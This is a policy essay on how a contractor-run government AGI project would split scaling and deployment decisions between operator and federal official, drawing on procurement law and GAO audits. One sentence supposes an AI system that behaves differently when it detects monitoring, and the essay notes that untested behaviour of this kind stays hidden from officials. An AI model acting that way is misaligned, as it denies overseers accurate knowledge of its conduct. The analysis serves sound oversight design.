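# When Contractors Frame the Options and Officials Approve: Scaling and Deployment Decisions in a Government AGI Project

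## Who prepares and who approves decisions in a contractor-run AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. Private companies are trying to build it. Some researchers and policy bodies have suggested that the US government should run an AGI project, or have planned for that possibility. The government might own the project and hire a company to operate it, as it already does at some national laboratories. The company would then prepare the large decisions, and a federal official would approve them.

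In an imagined case, an official at the Department of Energy receives a 300-page file about a new AI system on a Tuesday morning. A contractor trained and tested the system in a government data center and now wants to let it write and run code for the project's own research. The file contains three options: give the system to all 900 researchers at once, start with 200 of them under close monitoring, or wait ten weeks for more tests. The contractor recommends starting with 200 and asks for an answer by Thursday morning, because the machines it reserved for the system are idle. The official has a staff of four, none of whom has used the system. The official can legally refuse, but everything they know about the system comes from the contractor seeking approval.

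### Who owns, who operates, who decides

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement, the state owns a facility and a contractor runs it. For example, the Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a private partner operates it. In a GOCO project to build AGI, the government would own the buildings and the computers, and presumably the trained systems too, though that would depend on the contract. The contractor, or operator, would hire the researchers and run the training and the tests, so it would have nearly all the day-to-day knowledge of the project. A government officer, the deciding official, would have the legal authority to approve or refuse the big steps.

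The two most important kinds of decision are scaling decisions, which commit resources to training a more capable system, and deployment decisions, which put a trained system to use and set the terms of that use.

Scaling and deployment decisions rest on different evidence. At the time of a scaling decision the system does not exist yet, so the case for going ahead depends on what smaller systems did. That evidence is weak because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers, and researchers do not understand well how performance depends on training compute. Before a deployment decision, people can test the system itself. The two decisions also carry different risks. The money for a training run is spent whether or not anyone uses the result. An operator can usually switch off a deployed system, but cannot undo what it has already done.

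Deployment in the imagined case means use inside the project, with no access for anyone outside it. This still carries risks. Someone could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), a developer could misuse the system, or it could speed up AI research beyond what people can reliably oversee. Internal deployment also affects the next scaling decision, because a system that writes research code helps build its successor.

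Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four checkpoints in the life of a single model:

1. before pre-training, the long and expensive first phase of training;
2. after pre-training, before the further training that shapes the model's behavior;
3. before internal deployment, which the project could approve for some purposes and not for others;
4. before each expansion of the model's permissions, such as access to new data or computing resources.

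The first is a scaling decision and the last two are deployment decisions. The one after pre-training falls in between, because much of the money has been spent and the question is whether to continue. The technical teams would also report to the project's leadership regularly, perhaps quarterly, and whenever effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse cites company safety policies that called for new tests at every doubling at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. A deciding official would therefore face a steady stream of files, most of them less dramatic than the one that arrived on Tuesday.

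### From test plan to signature

The official receives a decision package containing test results, options, draft reasons and a recommendation. No government AGI project has ever produced such a package, so the sequence below is hypothetical, inferred from how a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) contract would divide the work.

1. Months earlier, the operator's evaluation team writes the test plan. It picks the abilities to test for, the methods, and the scores that would count as worrying. A government program office may comment.
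2. The operator's engineers run the tests on machines that the operator manages.
3. The operator's analysts interpret the results. They judge which odd scores reflect the system and which reflect a faulty test, and they order repairs or reruns.
4. The operator's managers settle on the options, estimate what each would cost in time and money, and choose one to recommend.
5. The operator's staff draft the reasons, possibly in a form that the official can adopt as the government's own.
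6. The government program office checks that the package is complete and adds a covering note.
7. The deciding official reads as much as two days allow and asks questions, which the operator's staff answer. Then the official signs, refuses or sends the package back.
8. The operator carries out the decision.

Government employees take part in three of the eight steps, and in one of those they only comment. The official reads nothing until the tests are finished and the options are written.

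Hastings-Woodhouse would give government a larger role in this sequence. Congress would create a civilian-led Board of technical experts with binding power over training at new compute thresholds and over the research uses of internal models. The Board would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe, and the project could proceed only if a supermajority of the Board approved. A separate risk-monitoring team would write its own report, with rough probabilities for each bad outcome.

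That is much more than one official with a staff of four. But the technical teams write the safety case, and in a GOCO project they would work for the operator. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. The Board would often have to choose between stopping the project and accepting an incomplete safety case. Accepting a case with more gaps would mean relying more on the judgment of whoever fills them.

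### Why the operator is more than an adviser

Federal purchasing rules classify contracted advice as "advisory and assistance services." The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines these as services that nongovernmental sources provide under contract to support or improve, among other things, policy development, decision-making, program management and research and development. The output may be information, advice, opinions, alternatives, analyses or evaluations, which together cover most of what a decision package contains.

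The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), its purchasing rulebook. The *FAR Overhaul* text on service contracts divides them into management and professional support, studies and evaluations, and engineering and technical services. It also bars agencies from awarding such contracts for policy-making, decision-making or managerial work that is the direct responsibility of agency officials. This helps protect inherently governmental functions, which are so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The council in charge of the FAR released the text as a model for agencies in September 2025, according to the announcement *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). It began formal rulemaking in June 2026 with the first four of twelve planned rules, according to a law firm's alert, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR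 Overhaul* (2026).

An older section of the Code of Federal Regulations lists advisory services and the operation of government-owned equipment and systems as separate types of service contract. An AGI operator would do everything in the advisory category while also running the systems, and it would be giving advice about its own operations.

Under the older FAR text, *Subpart 37.2*, an agency could hire advisers to get outside points of view and so "avoid too limited judgment on critical issues", or to develop alternative solutions to complex problems. A consulting firm can do this, but an operator advising on its own system cannot offer an outside view. The operator also has a financial interest in the decision. When it recommends a larger training run, it is recommending that the government keep paying it, probably more than before. If it advises against the run, it may be arguing for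 a smaller contract, whereas a consultant who advises against a purchase still earns the fee. This does not make the operator's advice wrong, since the operator knows the system best and has its own reasons to avoid a disaster that would endanger its employees. But the official cannot treat that advice as a second opinion, because no one else has advised the official yet.

Agencies have also struggled to tell which of their contracts include advice. GAO's *Defense Advisory and Assistance Service Contracts* (1997), a review by the office that audits federal spending for Congress, compared two figures for the Defense Department's advisory contracts in fiscal year 1996. The President's budget submission put them at about $3 billion, while GAO's own analysis of contract data, for selected categories of services, came to almost $12 billion. GAO could not reconcile the two, and several officials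 observed that the definition of advisory services was ambiguous, particularly for services related to research and development. The figures are thirty years old and concern ordinary defense contracts. But an AGI operating contract would consist largely of research and development, and both the old and the new FAR text exclude some basic research from the advisory category, so advice that decides whether a system goes into use could easily be part of a research contract that nobody had labeled advisory.

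### What exists in December 2026, and what people have proposed

The US government has no publicly known project to build AGI. Private companies train the most capable American systems, and federal agencies test some of them before release.

Several federal efforts could be mistaken for AGI projects because of their names or budgets. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has more than $5 billion in commitments and 278 projects, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, but its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defense policy law, requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", a term it leaves undefined. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and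 has no mandate to build anything. The Super Intelligence Force is led by four officials President Trump named and has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) reported in October in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its name reveals little about the technology, because the President ordered in September that "Super Intelligence" replace "Artificial Intelligence" as the official term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the new term covers ordinary AI too.

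In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes three forms a national project could take: the government could nationalize AI developers, start its own project, or enter a public-private partnership. It lists how to manage centralized control as an open research question. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, with the largest training runs at a single cluster. It acknowledges that the field has no consensus on who should build such systems.

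Adam Thierer argued against both government control and government ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few months later, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether centralizing AGI development would be wise and asks only how to make it less dangerous if it happens.

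The best available numerical estimate of how likely a government-led project is comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a study from about May 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online workshop. They were asked to suppose that a system that makes AI research on algorithms and architectures go ten times faster first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it. The question did not mention AGI by name. The average answer was 34%, and the participants' 90% confidence intervals ran, on average, from 11% to 61%. The participants also split the total by type of project.

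| Form of project | What it means | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Private contractor | One private laboratory does all the work under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government lab | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| Nationalization | A private laboratory starts the work and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
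| Legal compulsion | The government forces one private laboratory to do the work | 3% |

These are eleven people's guesses, and the guesses hardly changed after discussion. Past cases offered little guidance. Among the past American innovations the researchers collected, the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable AI developments. Four participants also thought that the faster AI advanced, the less time a slow-moving government would have to organize a project.

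The researchers counted any laboratory mostly owned by a government agency as a government lab, including Livermore, which has a private operator. A GOCO project at a single site therefore falls under the 4% for government labs, together with laboratories that agencies run themselves. Four participants thought a government lab unlikely because such labs are far behind industry in computing power and especially in talent. GOCO laboratories could also be part of a consortium or result from a nationalization, but the study has no separate figure for them. The split between preparing and approving decisions does not depend on who owns the facility, and would arise just as easily with a private contractor (9%). Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project that succeeded, so the approving official could almost as easily work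 for one of them as for a civilian department.

The study's definition of a government-led project may be its most useful part. It counts a project as government-led if the government decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and also acquires the finished model and so decides how to deploy it. These are roughly the scaling and deployment decisions. A footnote adds that "official decisionmaking authority" over starting and stopping is enough, even if a private company does the training. This is a sensible rule for a forecast, since someone has to be able to tell whether the event occurred. But it also covers a project in which a Department of Energy official signs a package after reading the summary and a third of the test results. The definition leaves open what, beyond that signature, would make the decision the government's own.

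## Where federal policy separates advice from decision

Federal contracting policy already has rules for this problem, although nobody wrote them with AI in mind. A statute reserves certain work for government employees. Guidance from 2011 adds that an official's signature is not enough if a contractor's work has left the official no real ability to decide otherwise. That describes the Tuesday official's situation quite accurately, but nobody can enforce the guidance in court.

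### What the statute reserves

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act, defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance" by federal employees. That wording is nearly circular, but the definition also covers work that requires discretion in applying government authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government. It includes binding the United States to act or not to act, by contract, authorization, order or other means, and having ultimate control over federal property and funds. Scaling and deployment decisions both fit this definition. A scaling decision commits federal money to a training run, and a deployment decision settles how people may use a trained system, which would be federal property if the contract made it so.

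The Act normally excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice, opinions or recommendations. It also excludes routine internal work, including "facilities operations and maintenance", which it lists with mail rooms, cafeterias and motor pools. Judging whether a strange test score reflects the model or a faulty test is a different sort of work, though an AGI operator might cite that phrase because it operates a facility.

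So officials must decide and contractors may advise. The Act has no rule for advice so complete that nothing is left to decide.

### The tests in Policy Letter 11-01

In March 2009 the President wrote that the line between work the government could contract out and work it had to keep had become blurred. Congress had already told the White House budget office to produce a single definition of the work the government had to keep. The budget office's Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) responded with guidance to agencies, *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The draft drew more than 30,350 comments, about 30,000 of them copies of one form letter asking the government to reserve far more work for its own employees. OFPP declined because agencies would have lost access to contractors' expertise. It kept the FAIR Act definition and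 wrote rules for applying it.

An agency starts with a list of 24 inherently governmental functions, none of which it may contract out. Several could come up in an AGI project, such as determining agency policy, directing intelligence operations, ordering changes in a contractor's work, and accepting or rejecting a contractor's products. If the work is not on the list and no other statute reserves it, the agency applies two tests, and work that meets either one is inherently governmental.

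The nature-of-the-function test covers sovereign powers, such as arresting people, sentencing them to prison or representing the country in an intergovernmental body. OFPP conceded that this test may have limited value, and it is little help here because private companies routinely train and deploy AI systems. Neither activity is sovereign by nature, though a particular use, such as directing combat, might be.

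The discretion test matters more. It applies when someone commits the government to one of two or more courses of action. A contractor may make that choice only if existing policies or orders set a range of acceptable decisions and provide for meaningful oversight, with an official's final approval whenever necessary. An AGI operator would face many such choices during a training run, such as whether to continue after a worrying intermediate result. Until the project has rules about intermediate results, the operator has no range to stay within, and the choice belongs to the government. A new project would have the fewest rules, so its officials would have to make the most decisions themselves.

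OFPP also gave contractors broad permission to develop options or carry out a course of action, as long as they have no authority to decide the overall course and an official can override them. They may emphasize certain conclusions. Unless the contract specifies otherwise, they may also choose their techniques, whom to consult, which research alternatives to explore, and how often to test. These freedoms are ordinary in research and consulting, but in an AGI project they would shape nearly everything the official knows about the system.

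Section 5-1(a)(1)(ii)(C) limits this permission, and it is the most important passage in the letter for an AGI project. A contractor may not perform a function if its involvement would be so extensive, or its product "so close to a final agency product", that it would effectively preempt the official's decision. The wording resembles a threshold that GAO used in 1981.

The limit is compatible with the permission only if it concerns what the official can do in practice. The Tuesday official can legally override the operator, but any official with authority to approve a document also has authority to refuse it. If that legal authority were enough, a contractor could write the whole document for an official to sign, and the limit would never apply. OFPP's suggested safeguards support this reading. An agency should spell out the contractor's responsibilities in the contract and have federal employees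 oversee the work and give final approval where necessary, which requires enough trained staff of its own to make "independent and informed evaluations".

### What makes an approval a rubber stamp

OFPP said in its response to comments that a contractor may draft a price negotiation memorandum, the document in which an agency justifies the price it pays, but that an official must review it meaningfully. The review is a "rubber stamp" if the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot independently evaluate the draft or consider alternatives. Daniel Gordon, the OFPP administrator who signed the letter, repeated the point to a Senate subcommittee eight days after the letter was published. In *Statement of the Honorable Daniel I. Gordon* (2011), he said that a government employee must review and approve whatever the government relies on to judge a price, without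 "rubber stamping" it.

OFPP applied the same principle to other documents that contractors prepare and officials approve. That principle is harder to satisfy for AI evaluations than for prices, because an official who doubts a price can find out what other buyers paid. If an operator reports that its model failed a hacking test in 38 of 40 attempts, an official who doubts the result would have to rerun the test or find someone else who could.

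The operator's lawyers could fairly argue, though, that "completely" is too strong a word and the dependence is only partial, because the official's four staff can read the package, ask questions and notice contradictions. The lawyers would have more trouble disputing the rest of the description, because the official cannot check whether monitoring 200 researchers would catch a dangerous failure, and cannot design a fourth option without knowing the system better. A literal reading of "completely" might permit this approval, but it would not fit well with the letter's stated policy that government action should result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials".

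### Supervising work that comes close to the line

Much of a decision package falls into an intermediate category. Contractors may perform closely associated functions, but the work risks intruding on a decision that belongs to an official. OFPP's examples include feasibility studies, strategy options, technical evaluations of bids and inspection services. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for such work. If they use a contractor, they must follow a checklist in Appendix C. For an AGI project, the agency would have to:

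- set ranges of acceptable decisions in the contract, and arrange in advance how officials will oversee the operator's choices and, where necessary, approve them;
- assign enough qualified federal employees, with the expertise to administer the work or perform it;
- keep this oversight from becoming "unauthorized personal services", in which officials supervise contractor staff as if they were government employees;
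- identify contractor staff and documents wherever Congress or the public might mistake them for the government's;
- avoid or reduce conflicts of interest.

The imagined project would do badly on this list. Four employees who have never used the system could not perform the work and would struggle to supervise it. If the official adopts the operator's draft reasons word for word, readers will take them for the government's. Disclosure would not remove the operator's conflict of interest. The rule on personal services also prevents officials from making up for missing expertise by directing the operator's engineers day to day. If adequate control would require such direction, the agency should not contract out the work.

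OFPP lists preparing a technical evaluation as an example of closely associated work, provided that the government has enough time and knowledge to evaluate alternative recommendations independently. The same contractor's report could therefore be acceptable at an agency with thirty specialists and unacceptable at one with four.

Critical functions carry a different risk, that the agency will lose control of its own mission. An agency may use contractors for them, but it needs enough capable employees to understand its requirements, formulate alternatives and manage the work. It must also be able to continue the work if the contractor defaults, using its own staff, another contractor or both. OFPP refused to publish a list of critical functions because they vary by agency. Testing frontier models would surely be critical for an agency whose mission was to build AGI. If the operator quit,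 the official's four staff could not run the next evaluation, and it is unclear how quickly another company could.

Before awarding a contract above a small-purchase threshold ($150,000 in 2011), the agency should document that the contractor's role will not preempt or inappropriately restrict senior managers' ability to develop options or take another course. This check is useful, but it comes too early for an AGI project, because at the time of the award the operator has trained nothing and the government may know almost as much as it does. The operator's knowledge advantage grows later. OFPP also calls for continuing reviews after the award. An agency that finds it has lost control of reserved work must strengthen its oversight or, if that fails, take the work back, for instance by hiring staff and letting part of the contract lapse.

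Each time officials make a final decision, they must also take appropriate steps to ensure that it reflects their own independent conclusions and not the contractor's. They must scrutinize the decision more closely when the contractor has supplied advice or recommendations, because, as OFPP explained, contractors "may not be motivated solely by the public interest". An official can still agree with the contractor on every point, but must have reasons beyond the contractor's word.

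Federally funded research and development centers, which include Livermore and most of the Energy Department's other national laboratories, may do closely associated and critical work under appropriate oversight, but they may not perform inherently governmental functions. In return for their unusual access to government data, as OFPP noted, the FAR requires them to operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, to be free of organizational conflicts of interest and to disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them. Full disclosure would help an official in an AGI project a good deal. Independence is harder to believe in when a center is recommending its own next training run, because its staff, budget and reputation depend on the decision, even though it may have no shareholders.

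### Six tasks in an AGI decision

No agency has applied these tests to an AGI project. The classification below is an inference from the wording of the policy.

| Task | Who may do it | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing evaluations | The operator, unless the contract specifies them | Arguable |
| Running evaluations | The operator | Clear |
| Setting pass thresholds | The operator may propose them, but officials should set them | Arguable |
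| Drafting options | The operator, under special oversight | Clear, unless the official cannot develop others |
| Recommending an option | The operator, with its conflict of interest addressed | Clear for advisers in general, arguable for an operator |
| Approving | Only a federal official | Clear |

Running tests counts as gathering information, which the FAIR Act normally leaves open to contractors. Approval must come from a federal official because it commits the government's money or property.

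Officials learn only about the dangers that someone tested for. If the operator never checks whether the system behaves differently when it detects monitoring, even officials who read the package very carefully will not find out. Choosing the tests looks like a matter of technique, which OFPP left to contractors, but the agency can solve much of this problem by specifying the most important evaluations in the contract.

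Thresholds are the hardest to classify. The operator can explain what a score means technically, but someone still has to decide, for example, that a model may be deployed if it can guide an amateur through three steps of a ten-step dangerous procedure, but not five. That is a value judgment about how much risk the public should bear, and the FAIR Act reserves to the government the value judgments involved in its decisions. If passing leads straight to deployment, whoever set the threshold has largely made the deployment decision, whereas a threshold is closer to advice if a pass is only recorded in a report. OFPP's purchasing rules favor official control, since contractors may draft statements of work but officials must approve them, along with the evaluation criteria.

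Contractors are clearly allowed to draft options, since OFPP's examples include strategy options. They may also recommend one. But advisers usually make recommendations about someone else's work. The FAR lists services that can come close to being inherently governmental, and the list, as reproduced in Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning*, has an entry for evaluating "another contractor's performance" but none for a contractor evaluating its own.

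Sorting the work task by task can make the operator's role look more harmless than it is. OFPP encourages the method, and Gordon wanted agencies trained in it, because a single function often contains both reserved and unreserved tasks. In this case, it leaves five tasks that the operator may perform at least in part. But the preemption limit depends on the full extent of the contractor's involvement, and OFPP told agencies to consider the "totality of circumstances". A company that only runs tests designed by the government leaves the official plenty to decide. The imagined operator also chose the tests, interpreted the results, wrote the options and picked one, and that combination is the part of the case most likely to breach the letter of the policy.

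### Whether an official can keep up with a training run

OFPP warned that time constraints can stop an agency from managing a contractor or can inappropriately restrict an official's power of final approval. In that case, having government employees do the work may be the only way to keep control. The letter gives the example of armed security in a volatile place, which may be inherently governmental if the official cannot foresee what will happen and so cannot specify acceptable conduct in advance.

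A fast training run has some of the same features. Suppose a run is planned to last ten weeks, and in the sixth week an intermediate version of the model starts solving security problems the operator had predicted it could not. The operator could continue, pause, or return to an earlier version and change the training data. A pause would leave costly machines idle. The official did not foresee the problem, and the contract sets no range of acceptable responses. By the logic of the security example, the decision belongs to the government, and perhaps the whole run does.

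But the government hired an operator because it could not run the training itself, and sending federal employees into the data center in week six would not change that. Setting limits before the run begins is more practical. The contract could require the operator to pause if the model's score on a specified test exceeds a set threshold, and to resume only with written approval. This would work only for problems that someone thought to test for. The contract would also have to specify whether training continues while the official deliberates. Stopping costs money but leaves the choice open, whereas continuing in effect approves each further day of training.

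The Thursday deadline in the imagined case has a weaker justification, because the operator created it by reserving machines. At twenty pages an hour, a plausible speed for technical material, 300 pages take fifteen hours to read, or nearly two full working days. The staff could divide the file, but then nobody would have read all of it, and they would still have little time to check anything. Two days could be enough for people who had followed the tests for three months and had one or two questions left, but it is not enough for this official, and the easiest remedy is to refuse the deadline.

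### What the policy binds in December 2026

In Section 6 of the letter, OFPP wrote that nobody should treat the letter as grounds for challenging an agency's action or inaction. If the official signs the package on Tuesday without understanding it, a critic can cite the letter in a hearing or an audit but cannot sue under it. Courts have a separate doctrine on delegation to outside parties.

The letter is addressed to the heads of civilian departments and agencies, so it would cover an Energy Department project. Whether it also applies to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies needs checking. Gordon testified that OFPP had not concentrated on the intelligence community, although its general principles "should serve all agencies well". This is a large gap, given how likely the forecasters quoted earlier thought military or intelligence control was.

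For defense service contracts, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation*, in force since February 1, 2026, requires a written determination that the contract includes no inherently governmental functions and no other work that Pentagon policy keeps from the private sector. For acquisition functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones, the contracting officer must also determine that military or civilian staff cannot reasonably be made available to do the work, and that such staff will oversee the contractor. This requirement is stricter than OFPP's call for special consideration, but it covers only acquisition functions, and testing a model for a deployment decision probably would not count as one.

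OFPP described the letter as concerned with federal procurement contracts, but some agencies can also fund research through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. If an AGI project used one, the letter might not apply, and the agency would need to write equivalent safeguards into the agreement.

Before planning a contract around the letter, an agency should also ask OFPP whether the letter is still in force. It has no expiry date, and the current overhaul of the FAR would not cancel it automatically, because it is a separate document. But the overhaul is removing requirements that are neither statutory nor essential, and OFPP could withdraw its own guidance too.

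The FAR's rules in subpart 7.5 have a firmer basis, though they are older. They implemented an earlier policy letter, 92-1, according to the US Department of Defense's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Inherently Governmental Functions* (1996). Gordon promised to change the FAR to reflect the 2011 letter. But a comparison of old and new text by the law firm Schwabe shows amendments to the main section only in 1997, 2006 and 2019. In that comparison, the section's list of reserved functions still lacks two that OFPP added in 2011: combat and deciding whether prices are reasonable.

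Even so, subpart 7.5 bars agencies from using contracts to perform inherently governmental functions, and the 2025 model text kept that ban. It also still requires agencies to determine in writing, before each service contract, that none of the work is inherently governmental. The text advises, but does not require, that the determination emphasize how far "conditions and facts" restrict the discretion, responsibility or accountability of officials who use the contractor's work. That advice is close to the preemption limit, and it would remain even if OFPP withdrew the letter.

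The government posted the model text online without formally publishing it in the Federal Register, and agencies had 30 days to adopt it through their own deviations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* reported that virtually all of them had done so by June 2026. That month the FAR Council proposed to make the changes permanent. Its *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) would move subpart 7.5 to a new subpart 37.3, alongside the other rules on service contracts, because planning a service contract requires knowing which work the government must keep. The council said the rewrite of Part 37 would not substantively change policy.

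It would, however, delete subpart 37.5, on the oversight of service contracts, which the FAR Council called nonstatutory and "rather generic". According to an earlier rule notice, *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*, that subpart requires agency heads to have specific policies in place, before they contract for services, to ensure that government personnel perform inherently governmental functions. Deleting it may have little effect, since the 2025 model text of Part 7 separately makes agency heads responsible for keeping those functions out of contracts.

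Comments on the move closed on July 23, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported that a second batch of proposed rules followed on September 18. That batch includes Part 35, which contains the conduct rules for federally funded research centers, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. On October 1, Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that the government had asked procurement official Kevin Rhodes to stay on in a limited role to help with the overhaul. Until a final rule takes effect, an agency hiring an AGI operator under an ordinary service contract would generally follow the model version of subpart 7.5 and would have to make the written determination before seeking bids.

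## What GAO found when contractors advised agencies

Thirty years before OFPP wrote its preemption limit, agencies gave GAO's auditors the same defense the Tuesday official would likely give. They said contractors only gave advice, because a federal official approved every policy or report before it went out. GAO rejected that defense in *Civil Servants and Contract Employees* (1981). It wrote that a contractor begins to perform a government function when its role in basic management is so extensive that the agency's "ability to develop options other than those proposed by the contractor is limited".

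This threshold depends more on the agency's abilities than on the contractor's conduct. A contractor could write excellent options and still exceed it if the agency could not have developed another option itself. An official's signature does not change that result. In 1979, GAO considered a small federal center that hired a contractor to negotiate final contract prices. A federal employee still signed the contracts, but GAO held that negotiating the price was so closely tied to awarding the contract that the center had to do it itself.

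GAO's threshold is vague because it relies on the word "limited". Every useful adviser limits the options somewhat, and GAO never specified how much was too much. OFPP's word, "preempt", sets a higher threshold, since the contractor must in effect take the decision away from the official. The Tuesday official's case would clearly meet GAO's threshold and probably OFPP's.

Some of the contractors in the 1981 examples resemble an AGI operator more than an ordinary consultant. The Energy Department paid about $500,000 for eight contractors to study whether a national power grid was feasible. The contractors did most of the work, and they included the utility industry, which had a stake in the answer. Energy officials could still make the final decision, but GAO concluded that the contracts allowed the contractors considerable influence over it. Another study cost only $9,900, but officials described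 it as the basic document for their policy decisions on regulating oil pipelines.

### The hearing examiners who only recommended

In the late 1980s the Energy Department hired a company to supply hearing officers for disputes over security clearances. The officers ruled on evidence, judged witnesses' credibility and made recommendations to an assistant secretary, who made the final decision. The department argued that the officers only gave advice, and that using outsiders made the process fairer.

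GAO (1989) disagreed in a legal opinion. It read federal policy as depending on how much discretion and value judgment people exercised "in the process of making a decision for the government". The assistant secretary's final say did not remove the judgment that had gone into the recommendation. GAO advised the department to change the contract or end it.

This opinion gives only limited support to the view that an operator's recommendation is already part of the government's decision. GAO described the hearing officers' work as quasi-judicial, and government policy already reserved judicial functions for the government. Nine years later, the FAIR Act generally left advice and recommendations open to contractors.

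GAO's comments on two other contracts may be more useful for an AGI project. One contractor had drafted congressional testimony for Energy officials, who reviewed the drafts before using them. GAO did not think that reviewing and editing a contractor's draft solved the problem, but it would have accepted the drafting if officials had already settled the policy. With a decision package, too, it is much less harmful for an operator to write up the reasons after the official has chosen than to deliver them along with the options.

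The other contractor ran a telephone hotline for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about Superfund, the program for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Its staff answered about 80 percent of questions while the caller waited, researched the rest and decided which ones to refer to EPA. GAO was uneasy about the referral decisions because contractor employees were using their own judgment about what the government needed to see. An AGI operator would make a similar choice whenever it decided that a strange test result was not worth reporting.

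### What the auditors could tell from 108 contracts

GAO (1991) was a much larger review, requested by a senator worried that consultants were doing the government's basic work. It examined 108 randomly selected consulting contracts at EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation. The contracts accounted for about $241 million in fiscal year 1988, or 60 percent of what the three agencies reported for such services. Eighty did not appear to involve governmental functions. GAO questioned parts of the other 28, most of which seemed inconsistent with both White House guidance and the agency's own. However, EPA had not yet issued its guidance when it awarded its contracts.

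GAO had doubts about a quarter of the contracts, but it could not conclude that contractors had performed governmental functions under any of them. The definition of a governmental function was too vague, and the contracts described the work too loosely. If a contract required a company "to assist" or "to support" an agency, the wording did not show who had done what. Officials generally maintained that they were in control, and the contract documents were not reliable evidence either way. GAO also warned that its results did not generalize to the whole government, or even to the agencies it had visited. Some of its doubts were about staffing limits and cost. In 26 cases the agency might have used a contractor to get around a limit on staff numbers, and in nine it might have paid more than its own employees would have cost.

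GAO also looked at the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of weapons, whose work is probably the closest in the review to judging AI evaluations. The office had fewer than 50 employees, and one nonprofit contractor provided all its support services. GAO picked seven task orders at random and asked for the contractor's reports and any documents showing that officials had used their own judgment.

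| Subject of the task order | What the office told or gave GAO |
|---|---|
| Strategic defense systems | The testing program ended, so officials had nothing to decide |
| Command and communications systems | The testing program ended, so officials had nothing to decide |
| Field artillery | Officials used the contractor's report only as background |
| Issues in operational testing | Officials used the contractor's report only as background |
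| Over-the-horizon radar | The responsible officer could not find a contractor's report and doubted that one existed |
| Close air support | Officials called the contractor's report a joint product |
| Anti-aircraft gun | The office supplied its own report, which raised issues missing from the contractor's |

(GAO's account of the radar case is not quite consistent, since it also wrote that it had received contractor reports for all seven.)

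The close air support case shows why identical text is weak evidence about who did the thinking. In March 1989 the office sent Congress a report that was "virtually identical" to the contractor's, from its organization to its conclusions. The only material difference was an added executive summary, and the office did not mention the contractor. But the office later found records showing that its staff had worked actively with the contractor and helped develop the report.

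For five of the other task orders, GAO could not tell how thoroughly officials had reviewed the contractor's work, and it drew no conclusion about whether the relationship was proper. The Pentagon objected that missing paperwork did not mean the contractor was performing governmental functions. That is a fair objection, but without the paperwork the office cannot show that its officials used their own judgment.

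### More than a signature

In its 1991 review, GAO mainly argued that decision-making power means "more than simply being a final authority or signatory to a document", and that officials must use discretion and make the value judgments throughout the process. This idea came largely from two symposiums that GAO held in June 1990 with agency officials, contractors, unions and academics, so it is expert opinion rather than a finding from the contracts the auditors examined. GAO then suggested guidelines for deciding when an agency could properly hire a consultant.

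The most demanding guideline requires officials to approve the analysis that leads to the options, as well as choose among them. In the imagined case, officials would have had to get involved months earlier, when the operator wrote its test plan.

An agency must also keep enough technical capability to prescribe, monitor and evaluate the contractor's work, and it should not let contracting erode that capability until it can no longer judge future contracts. This erosion seems likely in an AGI project, where the operator would learn more from each training run than the government would. For similar reasons, GAO wanted institutional memory to stay with the agency. It also wanted competition both at the first award and at renewal, so that no contractor could gain a monopoly on the expertise. Such a monopoly would be hard to prevent in an AGI project, because with each system the operator trained,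 fewer companies could replace it.

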